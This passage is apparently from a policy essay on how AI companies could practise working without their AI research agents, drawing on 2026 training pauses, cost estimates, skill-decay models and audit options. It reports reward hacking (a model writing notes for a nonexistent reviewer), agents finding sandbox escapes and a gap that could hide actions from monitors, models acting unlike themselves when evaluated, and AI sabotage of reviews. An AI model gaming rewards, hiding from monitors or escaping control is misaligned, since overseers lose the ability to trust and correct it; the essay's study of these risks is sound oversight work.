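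OpenAI also used AI to decide when to end the pause. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these, and one flaw the agents found in a widely used data compression program led its maintainers to publish a warning, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

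This makes sense when the worry is about weak security. If an agent finds a way out, people can try it themselves, so they do not need to trust the agent. But OpenAI also concluded that it had not found any route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. That conclusion relies partly on the agents having tried their best. An AI trying to keep a way out could leave it unreported, so a company that had withdrawn trust from its AI would need people, or at least a different AI, to do some of this testing.

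In October, METR and Redwood Research reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, though there is no suggestion that any did. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this.

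### Pauses at Anthropic

Anthropic paused some of its model training and testing after Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it paused outside organizations' cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also spent several weeks without its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward a model for succeeding. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which these tasks run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

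By August 31, the tests and most of the training had resumed, though some high-risk environments still had to wait for human review. Researchers seem to have kept using Claude throughout. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, which would be hard to explain if staff had lost access to it.

An earlier pause provides some evidence about human review. By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. An automated system flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide what to do about each, and the backlog grew. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as broken tasks or ways for a model to cheat, and reinstated them only after repairs.

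Some of the human reviewers had also dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. Anthropic does not report how often this happened, and the reviewers had automated help. Still, it suggests that people can become a bottleneck even when an AI does the first round of checking. If the organization stopped trusting the AI, people would have to do that round too.

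Starting in April, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from model training to safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The company can evidently reassign many people when it wants to, which would help after a withdrawal. But it has not published how long the newcomers took to become useful. Any records of this could give a rough estimate of how long experienced engineers need to learn a new job, though these engineers probably had Claude to help them.

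In February, Anthropic had also undone part of a training run. It noticed a model adding notes for "the reviewer" to its code, even in tasks that had no reviewer, and found other signs that the model was learning to win rewards dishonestly. The company went back to a copy saved before the behavior appeared, changed the training environments and continued from there. It lost only three days of training because it had a saved copy and knew roughly when the problem began.

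A company may get little warning before it has to withdraw trust from an AI system. In a later assessment of its security incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. It has since added tests for this behavior, including a security exercise that the model cannot solve without breaking the rules.

### Measuring the next pause

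The AI companies have had to stop some of their systems several times in a year, and they may well have to again. They could use the method that economists used in Italy to learn from those pauses how their researchers manage without the systems.

Suppose a company pauses its most capable model for 11 days. Three teams lose it, while three others keep the older model they were already using. In the previous 11 days, each group of teams finished 12 experiments that held up. During the pause, the first group finishes 6 and the second finishes 10. The first group's output has fallen by 6 and the second's by 2, so losing the model probably accounts for 4 of the first group's 6 missing experiments.

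The company should keep counting experiments after the model comes back. If the first group then finishes 15 in 11 days while the second returns to 12, the first group has made up 3 of the 4 missing experiments. Most of the missing work was only delayed, as with the student who had put things off until the study was over. But for a release that had to happen during the pause, the delay would have been as bad as losing the work.

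These comparisons would be rough. Teams that use the most capable model probably do different work from other teams, and small numbers of experiments vary by chance. Some people would also be busy dealing with whatever caused the pause, and their missing output would look like an effect of losing the AI. The company could reduce this last problem by recording how much time each team spent on the incident.

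The three teams would probably switch to the older model, so the comparison would measure only how much the newest AI adds over the older one. To learn about work without AI, the company could ask one team to give up the older model too, since the pause has already disrupted that team's plans.

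## What exercises cost and how often to hold them

Unlike a pause forced by a security incident, a withdrawal exercise is optional, so someone has to persuade the company's managers that it is worth two weeks of slower research. Google has described in general terms what its disaster drills cost, but no AI company seems to have done the same for working without AI, so the discussion of costs below relies mostly on estimates and arguments.

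### The costs

Google's DiRT exercises occupy hundreds of engineering and operations staff over several days and disrupt productivity considerably. In *Weathering the Unexpected*, Krishnan admits that they have also caused accidental outages and lost revenue. She does not put a price on any of this, but she thinks the exercises are worth the money. She points out that an accident during a companywide drill at least happens when all the right people are available to deal with it.

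An AI company would also risk accidents during an exercise. A researcher who has not launched a training run by hand for a year might overwrite a dataset or leave an expensive job running all weekend. Switching off the AI systems that monitor the company's agents could add to the risk, because agents elsewhere in the company would still be working. Those monitors should stay on unless the exercise is specifically about replacing them.

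Computing power may also sit idle, since people working by hand start fewer experiments. If a group rents 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each and leaves half of them unused for two weeks, it wastes $336,000. The group could avoid most of this by arranging in advance to lend the chips to another team.

Delaying safety work may be the most serious harm an exercise does. If alignment researchers work at half speed and the release date stays the same, the company will release its model with less evidence that it is safe. The problem is worse if the safety teams give up their AI while the teams making models more capable keep theirs. A company could include both kinds of team, or hold the exercise just after a release, when fewer safety decisions are waiting. Researchers would probably cope better just after a release than in a busy month, and the organizers should allow for that when they interpret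 the results.

Finally, the exercise may tire or annoy people. Krishnan describes the staff of Google's command center as "low on sleep and high on caffeine", and some of the South Koreans who gave up chatbots for four days worked overtime. Many software developers declined to join METR's experiment because they did not want to work without AI. If an exercise annoyed a good researcher so much that she quit, the company would lose some of the fallback capacity it was trying to measure.

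### A formula for lost output

The company can estimate the output it would lose directly with a simple formula:

lost output = p × f × (1 − u)

Here p is the share of staff who work unaided, f is the fraction of the year they do it for, and u is their productivity without AI as a fraction of their productivity with it. If everyone works unaided for two weeks out of 52, p is 1 and f is about 3.8%. The loss then depends on u:

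| Productivity without AI (u) | Annual output lost |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.5% |
| 0 | 3.8% |

Output cannot fall below zero, so the direct loss cannot exceed p × f, or 3.8%, however much the AI improves. If unaided productivity fell from half of normal to a tenth, the direct loss would less than double.

However, the formula leaves out everyone who is not working unaided. It is also easy to put too high a value of u into it, because some of the work in an exercise is useful only as a test. Take the invented two-week exercise for forty people, in which 24 worked without AI. They spent only four of the ten days on real research. If they worked at half their normal speed on those days, they produced two days' worth of useful output in two weeks, so u was 0.2 rather than 0.5. The full cost might look like this:

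| Cost | Person-weeks |
|---|---|
| 24 people lose 80% of two weeks' output | 38.4 |
| Six people run the exercise for two weeks | 12 |
| Eight people who keep their AI spend three days on test tasks | 4.8 |
| Staff check twelve old reports beforehand, at two days each | 4.8 |
| Staff design the other tasks and grade the results | 4 |
| Total | 64 |

The formula covers only the 38.4 person-weeks in the first row, or 1.8% of the group's annual output. The total is 3.1%, equivalent to stopping the whole group for eight working days. Repairs would add to this, but the company would need to make them even if no exercise had revealed the faults.

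The estimate would be too high if people merely postponed some work and caught up quickly once the AI came back, and too low if another team had to wait for their results or someone made a mistake that took weeks to undo. Setting p by headcount can also skew the estimate. If the 24 people and their agents normally produce three-quarters of the group's output, p should be 0.75 rather than 0.6.

### What the company gets in return

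The most immediate benefit of an exercise is a list of faults to repair, such as a password that only an agent has. The first exercise will probably reveal the most faults. If the second reveals few new ones, the company could wait longer before the next, unless it has since changed its systems.

People also get some practice, though two weeks a year is not much. The third benefit is better decisions about deference. Suppose a company plans to stop having people check its AI's analysis of safety tests. If an exercise shows that only one person could resume the checking, the company might keep three people doing it. This may be the most valuable benefit, but only if managers are willing to change the plan because of what the exercise shows.

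The less likely a real withdrawal is, the larger these benefits have to be. As a rough calculation, suppose managers think there is a 10% chance of a withdrawal in the coming year. To break even, an exercise that takes 64 person-weeks then has to save 640 person-weeks when the withdrawal happens. That is 16 weeks of work for all forty people, which seems a lot to expect from one exercise. At a 50% chance, it has to save only 128 person-weeks, or just over three weeks for the group.

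Pauses at several AI companies in 2026 suggest that the chance of temporarily losing a model is not small, but few of those pauses clearly left researchers without AI help. The research time an exercise saves may therefore not be enough to justify a large one every year. The stronger reason to hold one is that a company unable to check its AI might release a dangerous model, which could do far more harm than losing a few months of work.

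### Testing and training

Skills fade between exercises, so a company that practices only once a year has to build far more skill than it needs each time to have enough left a year later. This makes a yearly exercise better suited to testing people's skills than to maintaining them.

Suppose a skill fades by 10% a month without practice, an invented rate, and the company never wants it to fall below a required level of 1. The table shows how high each practice session would have to raise it:

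| Time between practice sessions | Skill needed after each session |
|---|---|
| One month | 1.11 |
| Three months | 1.37 |
| One year | 3.54 |

Training has to be frequent because two weeks of work are unlikely to raise anyone's skill to three and a half times what the job requires, while a short monthly session only has to replace the 10% that people have lost since the last one. How frequent depends on how quickly each skill fades.

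Tests can be much less frequent. A good test needs new cases that people have checked carefully, which take a lot of work to prepare, and a single month's loss of skill would usually be too small to detect. Testing once or twice a year makes more sense, with another test after any change that could make the last result out of date, such as an AI taking over a new part of the work or the person who knew the pipeline best leaving.

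The company should also test people shortly before a practice session. If researchers practice every three months and always take the test the following day, their scores will show them at their best. When a real withdrawal happens, they might have gone almost three months without practice.

Researchers can practice without using real work. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical education which found that simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. An AI company could save the logs and code from failed training runs and have researchers diagnose the failures by hand. These runs would probably cover a narrower range of problems than real work does, so the company would have to check that the researchers could also solve unfamiliar ones.

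### Rules for reactor operators and pilots

Some industries already require people to practice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses nuclear reactor operators, and eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* gives its rules as of August 2026. To keep an active license at a power plant, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts, before returning to normal duty.

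Under the rules, each training program lasts up to two years and the next must follow promptly, so training is effectively continuous. Operators must practice some tasks every year, including shutting down the plant and responding to a loss of coolant, and others every two years, such as dealing with a malfunction in certain automatic controls. They can do much of this practice on a simulator. They are tested separately, with an operating test every year and, according to the NRC, a written examination every two years. Anyone who does badly may have to complete an accelerated training program.

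The minimum for reactors that do not produce power is far lower, at four hours a quarter. All of these numbers may change, because NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists a proposed rule, dated June 2026, that affects the part of the regulations containing them.

Gan and Gan suggest that organizations could adopt the same three elements to preserve people's ability to check work. For AI research, they might look like this:

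| Rule for reactor operators | Possible rule for researchers |
|---|---|
| A minimum number of shifts each quarter | A minimum number of reports reviewed without AI each quarter |
| An operating test every year | A yearly test on reports with planted errors |
| 40 supervised hours after too few shifts | Several unaided reviews with a practiced colleague before reviewing alone |

The comparison has one important weakness. An operator's ordinary shift counts toward the minimum even if the plant's automation works normally throughout, but a researcher can direct agents every day and get almost no practice working without them. A company would therefore have to count unaided work rather than time on the job. Gan and Gan would base the minimum on how many errors people need to be able to find, rather than on a number of hours.

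An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. This ensures some recent experience, but it doesn't measure how much the pilot flies by hand, so a pilot could meet the requirement while leaving most of each flight to the autopilot.

In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, noted an increase in errors when pilots flew by hand. It encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights. Three years later, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA could not readily determine how often pilots flew by hand and had no process for ensuring that pilots who used automation could still fly well without it. Gan and Gan, who recount this history, also cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted how well they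 flew a landing approach by hand better than total flying experience did.

An AI company could easily repeat the FAA's mistake by encouraging its researchers to work without AI now and then. Busy people would probably do it less often than they intended, and nobody would know. A simple log of which tasks each person did unaided, and when, would avoid this.

### One day a week without AI

Park and colleagues have made one of the few attempts to calculate how much unaided work people need. They simulated 100 people who could either do tasks themselves or delegate them to an AI. Each person had a skill level between 0 and 1, which rose when they did a task and fell when they delegated one. People delegated more if the AI was much better than they were, or if everyone else was delegating. The researchers fixed the AI's ability at 0.9 and then required people to do a certain share of tasks without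 it:

| Tasks people had to do without AI | Final skill level |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

From this, Park and colleagues conclude that one day a week without AI preserves 92% more capability, because the simulated people end at 0.305 instead of 0.159. They start at about 0.8, so even with the weekly day they lose roughly 60% of their capability and end well below 0.5, which Park and colleagues treat as the threshold for resilience. Among the policies they tested, only the one requiring people to do 40% of tasks, or two days' worth a week, without AI reaches that threshold.

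They estimate that people would be about 20% less productive on days without AI. In the cost formula, u is then 0.8, and one day a week without AI would reduce annual output by 4%. But they do not explain where the 20% comes from, and researchers who depend on agents might lose far more. The reduction would be 10% if u were 0.5, and 18% if u were 0.1.

The results also depend on the assumptions that the AI can take over about 70% of people's tasks and that a person's ability can be described by a single number, although a real researcher might forget how to debug a training run while remembering how to design an experiment. Park and colleagues acknowledge that current evidence supports their estimates of how fast skills decay, but not the model's prediction that skill collapses once AI passes a certain level of ability.

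The model is still a useful warning against relying on a yearly exercise for practice. Even the simulated people with no required practice worked without the AI 5% of the time, because it failed at random. A two-week exercise is only 3.8% of the year. If the model were right, people who got no other practice would lose most of their skill despite the exercise.

### The price of a minimum standard

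Instead of fixing the amount of practice, a company could fix a level of performance that its people must always be able to reach. Gan and Gan calculate what this would cost in their simulation of organizations with automated checkers. The organization must keep enough skill to find at least half of all errors whenever its checker fails, with 5% false alarms. Its cost in each period includes practice, training and the expected harm from errors it misses, in arbitrary units:

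| Checker | Lowest cost without a standard | Extra cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 1.835 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 1.203 | 0 |
| Most informative | 0.701 | 0.106 |

With either of the weaker checkers, the standard adds no cost because the organization would keep that much skill anyway. With the best checker, the organization would otherwise let its people's skill decline until they found only about a fifth of errors, so to meet the standard it must pay for more practice and training, which raises its total cost by about 15%.

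Even so, the total of 0.807 is a third lower than it would be with the intermediate checker. The organization could meet the standard and still keep most of the reduction it gained from the better checker. The 15% is illustrative, like the simulation's other figures, and a stricter standard could raise the total much more. Finding 99% of errors, with the same rate of false alarms, would take more than six times the skill that the organization has with the intermediate checker.

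The organization with the best checker would not meet the minimum standard voluntarily, even though it bears all the losses from its errors, because a rare failure adds little to its expected losses. The standard applies however rare the failure is, so nobody has to estimate how often it will happen. A company that has never had to withdraw trust from its AI would mostly be guessing.

### When other people bear the harm

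A company has even less reason to pay for practice if other people bear some of the harm from its mistakes. Suppose a year of unaided practice costs $1 million and prevents $2.5 million of expected harm. The practice is worthwhile for society. But if the company would bear only 30% of the harm, practice saves it $750,000 in expected losses, so it would be $250,000 better off on average without the practice.

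The same thing happens in Gan and Gan's simulation. With the intermediate checker, an organization that bears 30% of the harm keeps less than a quarter of the skill that a fully responsible one would. When the checker fails, its people find 23% of errors instead of 50%. If it bore less than about 3% of the harm, it would never pay for training or practice.

An organization that bears only part of the harm would also have more reason to oppose a minimum standard. One that bears all of it could meet the standard at no extra cost with the two weaker checkers, but one that bears 30% would have to pay more with all three checkers.

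An AI company is probably in this position. If it released a model that deceived its users or helped someone attack a hospital's computers, much of the harm would fall on people outside it. But the company would pay the whole cost of its exercises and might fall slightly behind competitors that held none. Legal liability would give it more reason to invest. Gan and Gan point out that this might not be enough, because even a fully responsible organization can fall below a standard that nobody requires it to meet. A rule that applied to every leading AI company would also remove the competitive disadvantage.

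### A possible schedule

A company could combine short, frequent practice with occasional tests. For the group of forty, an invented yearly schedule might look like this:

| Activity | How often | Annual cost in person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Two people on each team check that they can log in and start and stop a job without an agent | One hour a month | 3 |
| Everyone does real work without AI, at half their normal speed | Half a day every two weeks | 52 |
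| Everyone reviews reports with planted errors | Half a day, twice a year | 8, plus preparation |
| Three teams take part in a full exercise | Two weeks, once a year | 64 |

The total is 127 person-weeks, or about 6% of the group's annual output. Much of this is practice time, which can produce something useful if researchers use it to rerun experiments that their AI has already reported on. The group would then have more conclusions that a person had reproduced, and it could keep using them if it later stopped trusting the AI.

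Half a day every two weeks is a guess, and the tests would show whether it was enough. If scores fell from one year to the next on tests of similar difficulty, the company could increase the practice or concentrate it on the fading skills. If scores held steady, the company could try reducing the practice.

A company that cannot spare 6% should probably shrink the full exercise before cutting the practice. With one unaided team instead of three, the exercise would take about 38 person-weeks instead of 64. One team would still find most of the missing passwords and unwritten instructions, but the company would not learn what happens when three teams need the same engineer at once.

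## What a passed or failed exercise proves

Suppose the group of forty holds its two-week exercise and the deception team passes every task. This does not prove that the group's managers could withdraw trust from the AI if they had to, partly because a weak team can pass a short test by luck.

In the review task, each team had to find at least three of four seeded errors and reject no more than one of eight sound reports. A team that finds half of all errors and wrongly rejects 5% of sound reports would still pass about 29% of the time. A team that finds 90% of errors, with the same false-alarm rate, would pass about 89% of the time. If managers initially thought they were equally likely to have either kind of team, a pass should make them about 75% confident that they have the better one. A fail should lower their confidence from 50% to about 13%.

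In this test, then, a fail is stronger evidence than a pass. The company could partly correct for this by repeating the test, since a second pass on new reports would raise the managers' confidence to about 90%. But even a team that is certainly good at the exercise might not cope with a real withdrawal. To conclude that it would, the managers also have to assume that:

- the exercise resembled a real withdrawal
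- it tested the tasks that would matter
- people will keep their skills until the next exercise
- the company's leaders would actually withdraw trust
- the fallback does not depend on earlier work by the AI that might be wrong.

If the managers were 90% sure of each of the five assumptions and treated them as independent, they would be 59% sure of all of them. That figure is probably too low, because a company that is careful about one is likely to be careful about the others. Still, any one assumption could fail in a company that got the other four right.

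### How each assumption can fail

In the invented exercise, the engineers who run the computing cluster belong to another group and keep their AI. If the cluster broke down on the fourth day and an agent repaired it in twenty minutes, the deception team would hardly notice. After a real withdrawal, the engineers would have lost the agent too, and everyone would have to wait while a person worked out the repair. Gan and Gan warn against extrapolating from "an impressive demonstration with every resource available". They add that errors may be more common than usual during a real interruption, because whatever disabled the automated checker may have introduced errors elsewhere.

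A record of coping with brief outages is also weak evidence that an organization can cope with long ones. Two checkers might each be unavailable 20% of the time, one in short interruptions and the other in long ones. In Gan and Gan's model, the first unit of human skill is worth 78% more during an interruption if interruptions tend to last than if each period's outcome is independent of the one before.

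The team might also pass an exercise that tests the wrong tasks. Suppose the AI's analyses became unreliable when the researchers started testing groups of models that work together, but the exercise used old reports about single models. The researchers would have shown that they can find errors in work the AI still does well. Gan and Gan therefore recommend testing people on the cases they would face during an interruption. If a checker fails because the work has changed, people have to take over that same unfamiliar work. A company could take some test cases from its newest project, although it would need more time to verify them.

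A standard high enough for accidental errors may be too low for sabotage. If a misaligned AI plants 20 errors, reviewers who find 90% of errors have only about a 12% chance of finding all 20, assuming each is equally hard to find. Reviewers who find 99% have about an 82% chance.

A team's skills can fade soon after it passes an exercise. If the team has 20% more skill than the standard requires and loses 10% a month without practice, it will fall below the standard by the end of the second month. A company could give each result an expiry date and void the result early if someone essential leaves.

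The assumption about leaders is the hardest to test, because an executive who signs a practice order to delay a release knows that the release will go ahead. In a real case, she might give up months of revenue while a competitor prepares to release its own model.

Anthropic's policies show how much a decision to pause AI development can depend on competitors. In the first version of its safety framework, the company committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The commitments in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) are more conditional. Under one of them, if Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too, it would delay development as needed until it had a strong argument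 that it had contained the catastrophic risks. This commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In cases its commitments do not cover, the company would "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. The concern is serious, but it means that researchers who can work without their AI might never receive the order to do so.

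It may also be unclear who would give the order. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the updated safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes fail to make clear who has the authority to decide. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose warning levels that executives and technical staff could agree on before a crisis. For example, isolated incidents in real use would be level 2, and a consistent pattern across several uses would be level 3. If a company attached an action to each level, its executives would have less to argue about when a crisis came.

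Finally, the fallback may depend on the AI's past work without anyone noticing. Suppose the deception team reruns an experiment by hand and compares the result with a table of earlier scores. The AI compiled that table two years ago and got a column wrong. The organizers barred the AI's guide, its labels and its unchecked code, but overlooked the table. The observers could look for such cases by listing everything the team consulted and who, or what, produced it.

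A manager who accounts for these limits could still report a useful result: "In March, three people on the deception team reran one experiment in four days without the AI or its guide. The cluster engineers still had their AI. This result expires in June, or earlier if any of the three leaves." That is less satisfying than "we could withdraw trust", but it gives the people who approve releases a much better idea of what they can count on.

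### Objections to exercises

If a company cares about the results, staff will train for the test. This is good if they train by reviewing reports without AI, but not if they only remember that one report in twelve usually has a reversed sign. The organizers could include one kind of error that has never appeared in practice or in an earlier exercise. If staff find most of the familiar errors and almost none of the new kind, they have probably learned the test, unless the new errors were harder to find.

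Managers might choose their best people for the exercise, or test several teams and report only the best result. If three weak teams each have a 29% chance of passing the review task, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will pass. Choosing teams by lot and reporting every result would prevent most of this. A company can reasonably test its best people as well, since it would call on them in an emergency, but it should describe the result as theirs and check that they would be available in one.

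A harder objection is that managers will treat a pass as permission to defer more. Suppose the organization with the intermediate checker in Gan and Gan's simulation passed a test that required its people to find half of all errors alone. If it took this accurate result as a reason to adopt the best checker and let practice lapse, its people would eventually find only about a fifth of errors alone, and the result would no longer hold.

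The best reply is that a pass should justify only the amount of deference that existed during the exercise, and that the company should test people again after handing over more work. A company under pressure might ignore this rule, so the reply doesn't fully answer the objection. But managers who never test anyone can also hand over more work, and they would know less about what they were giving up.

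A failed exercise might persuade leaders that withdrawing trust would do too much harm. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that leaders are more likely to authorize drastic shutdowns if they know the harm would be manageable. He is writing about emergencies in which governments might have to shut down networks or power supplies, but the same reasoning applies to a company. An executive who has just learned that her researchers would need six months to recover might keep using a suspect AI.

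However, recovery would take six months whether or not anyone had measured it, and without the exercise she would find out during a real emergency. Organizers can make a failure less discouraging by reporting what it would take to fix the problem. An estimate of six months is, by itself, a reason to avoid withdrawing trust, but adding "unless we train a second engineer this year" gives the organization a reason to train one.

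An AI that knows about an exercise may also behave differently while it lasts. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe evidence that AI systems can adjust their behavior when they detect an evaluation. This matters less here than it would in a test of the AI, because the exercise mostly tests people. But if the AI lets people stop six practice jobs, that is only weak evidence that it would cooperate with a real withdrawal.

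Gruetzemacher also suggests that good preparation could deter a misaligned AI from trying to escape human control, because the AI would be less certain of succeeding. This is speculative, but if he is right, an AI might also learn something from a failed exercise, so a company should keep the detailed results where its AI systems cannot read them.

### When people can no longer follow the research

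The strongest objection is that exercises will stop being relevant. They depend on people being able to do the research with enough practice. Once AI research goes beyond what any person can understand, practice will not help, and nobody will need a team that can rerun today's experiments by hand.

The essay from Redwood Research gives reasons to expect that human work will at least become too slow. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest that AIs no more capable than top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast. At that speed, a single AI would do in one month what takes a person two and a half years, and a company could run thousands of them. They hope that the first AIs people defer to will make later ones safer to defer to. They tentatively estimate a more than 90% chance that these first AIs would manage the risks, if the AIs started out well enough aligned and had a small or moderate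 lead, such as a month, over outside dangers. Redoing the AIs' work by hand could easily use up that month.

But for most of the essay, Greenblatt and Stastny assume that developers have already dealt with scheming. If a company withdraws trust because its AI may be working against it, the AI's speed makes the problem worse. That assumption would also be in doubt, so the 90% estimate would no longer apply.

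People may also not need to continue the research. Gan and Gan's point that a company needs little human reserve if it can safely wait applies here too. Different responses require very different amounts of understanding:

| What people do after withdrawing trust | What they need to understand |
|---|---|
| Stop the AI's jobs and cancel its access | Where the jobs run and how to end them |
| Delay a release and keep an older model in use | What the delay would cost, and whether the older model is safe |
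| Check one important decision | The evidence for that decision |
| Continue the research | The research itself |

As AI research becomes harder to follow, a company will probably lose the ability to continue the research itself, though it might still be able to stop the AI years later. Exercises could gradually spend less time testing whether people can run experiments and more time testing whether they can stop the AI, hold back a release and return to an earlier system that they understood.

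Waiting is enough only if the company can safely wait as long as its researchers need. The eight researchers took five months to reach their minimum acceptable rate of sound experiments. If the company could hold back the next model for six months while customers used the current one, the researchers would have time. But if the suspect AI had also designed the current model's safeguards, the company might have to withdraw that model within days.

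Competitors could also shorten the time a company can safely delay. Greenblatt and Stastny emphasize dangers from outside the company, such as a rival's misaligned AI or a hostile government, and a company that stopped its own AI might be less able to respond to them. The company could not judge this alone. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, recommend that AI companies and governments develop emergency procedures together. These might include asking other developers to wait, which would give the company more time.

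Checking selected decisions is the least secure of these alternatives. Gan and Gan acknowledge that their framework does not cover errors that people cannot evaluate. For errors that people can evaluate, they would still need about four times the trained skill of the simulated organization with the intermediate checker to find 99% of sabotage attempts, even with 20% false alarms. Gan and Gan conclude that delays, suspensions and a second checker would then have to provide more of the protection.

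So the objection is probably right about continuing the research, at least in the long run, but it is a much less convincing argument against testing whether people can stop the AI and wait. A company could also deliberately preserve people's ability to make some decisions. For instance, it might require its AI to support every release with at least a few experiments that a person could rerun, even if nobody fully understood how the AI had designed the model. This would slow the AI down, and the company might drop the requirement under competitive pressure.

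### What should follow a result

Before the exercise begins, a company should decide what it will do after a pass or a fail. Otherwise, the people who would have to give up an AI tool or spend money on training could argue afterward that the test was unfair.

Suppose the deception team stops all six practice jobs in time and finds three of the four seeded errors. But only one person can defend the rerun experiment, and nobody can find out why a training run failed. The company could respond in four ways:

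| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Repair | Someone writes down the missing filter settings by the end of the month |
| Narrower deference | Until the team passes a retest, a person reruns one in five of the AI's experiments that the release depends on |
| Retest | Within three months, two different people rerun a new experiment from the notes |
| Explicit acceptance | The company decides not to teach anyone to debug training runs, and an executive signs a statement of the risk |

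The team does not need to repeat the whole exercise, only the tasks it failed, with new cases.

Until the team passes, the company should plan as if it could not do those tasks at all, even if training starts next month. Gan and Gan likewise do not count a promise to retrain as a reserve.

Explicitly accepting dependence on AI can be a reasonable choice. Training people to debug by hand might cost more than it is worth if the company could safely wait several months for outside help. The signed statement should describe what the company can no longer do without its AI, why it accepts this, what it would do if the AI proved untrustworthy, and when it will reconsider. The board should also see the statement.

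The statement should also specify whether withdrawal would be very expensive or impossible. Gruetzemacher makes this distinction for AI systems that are already operating outside anyone's control. If regaining control would be extremely costly, people need a plan for responding, but if it would be impossible, they can only prepare beforehand to prevent the situation. Similarly, a company that could recover in a year at great expense can plan for that year. A company that could not recover at all would depend entirely on its AI being trustworthy, so it should demand much stronger evidence of that before deferring any further.

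### Who could verify a result

A company that grades its own exercise has reasons to be lenient, especially if a fail would delay a release. Internal oversight could help. Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies create a board to oversee how they use their most advanced systems internally, and a team to supervise that use day to day. The team could follow up on repairs, and the board could approve any statement of acceptance. Because both would still be part of the company, someone outside it should verify important results.

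The verifier needs some financial independence. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, which audits AI companies, took no payment for an audit involving Google DeepMind. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using several companies' models. AVERI's Miles Brundage has suggested paying for audits on a larger scale through a pooled industry fund, or under a rule that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors.

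The same rule would work well within an exercise. The company could pay, while the verifier chose the teams, picked the date within an agreed period and kept the test cases secret. The verifier should also see every result, including those of teams that failed. If the verifier accepted credits for using the company's AI, it should not spend them on analyzing the exercise.

Confidentiality should be less of a problem than it was in METR's assessment of Anthropic. Without revealing what an experiment was, a verifier could report that two people failed to rerun it within four days. The detailed list of faults would be more sensitive, because it might include security weaknesses, but the public would not need to see it.

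### Current commitments and laws

Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, sets rules for its public Risk Reports, outside reviews of them, and its own governance. None of these rules requires Anthropic to test whether its staff could do safety research without AI.

In the policy, Anthropic says it expects that once AI can automate research and development, AI systems might do much of the research behind its risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommends that developers then apply very high standards of evidence and consider carefully whether much of the key evidence is suspect. If they concluded that it was, they would need people who could produce new evidence, and an exercise would show whether they had such people.

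Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports must have expertise in how tests of AI can mislead, incentives to be candid, and no financial interest in the company, and they publish their findings. The same criteria would suit whoever verifies an exercise. But a full external review is mandatory only if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. By then, the staff may have gone a long time without practice.

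In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request earlier reviews. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but it checks whether the company followed its main procedures rather than how well they worked.

Anthropic could add exercises without changing the policy much. When it describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it commits to keeping that safeguard in place or reporting noteworthy changes. If it listed its staff's ability to check results without AI as a safeguard, it would have to report a significant decline in that ability, which it could hardly detect without testing people.

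A voluntary commitment might not last. The Future of Life Institute found that the world's largest AI companies have weakened key safety commitments, Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C. It also found that developers' frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits".

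The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement, since it requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Gan and Gan point out that it does not specify how those people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify their competence for a period when part of the AI is unavailable. An AI used only for research inside the company that built it also might not count as high-risk.

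Laws could apply to internal research systems in other ways. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts on AI in the United States and the EU, and found that in most cases lawmakers had used "deploy" in a way that could cover more than a public or commercial release. Lawmakers would still have to add a requirement to test unaided work. They might borrow one from a developer, since GovAI reports that companies' safety frameworks have served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York.
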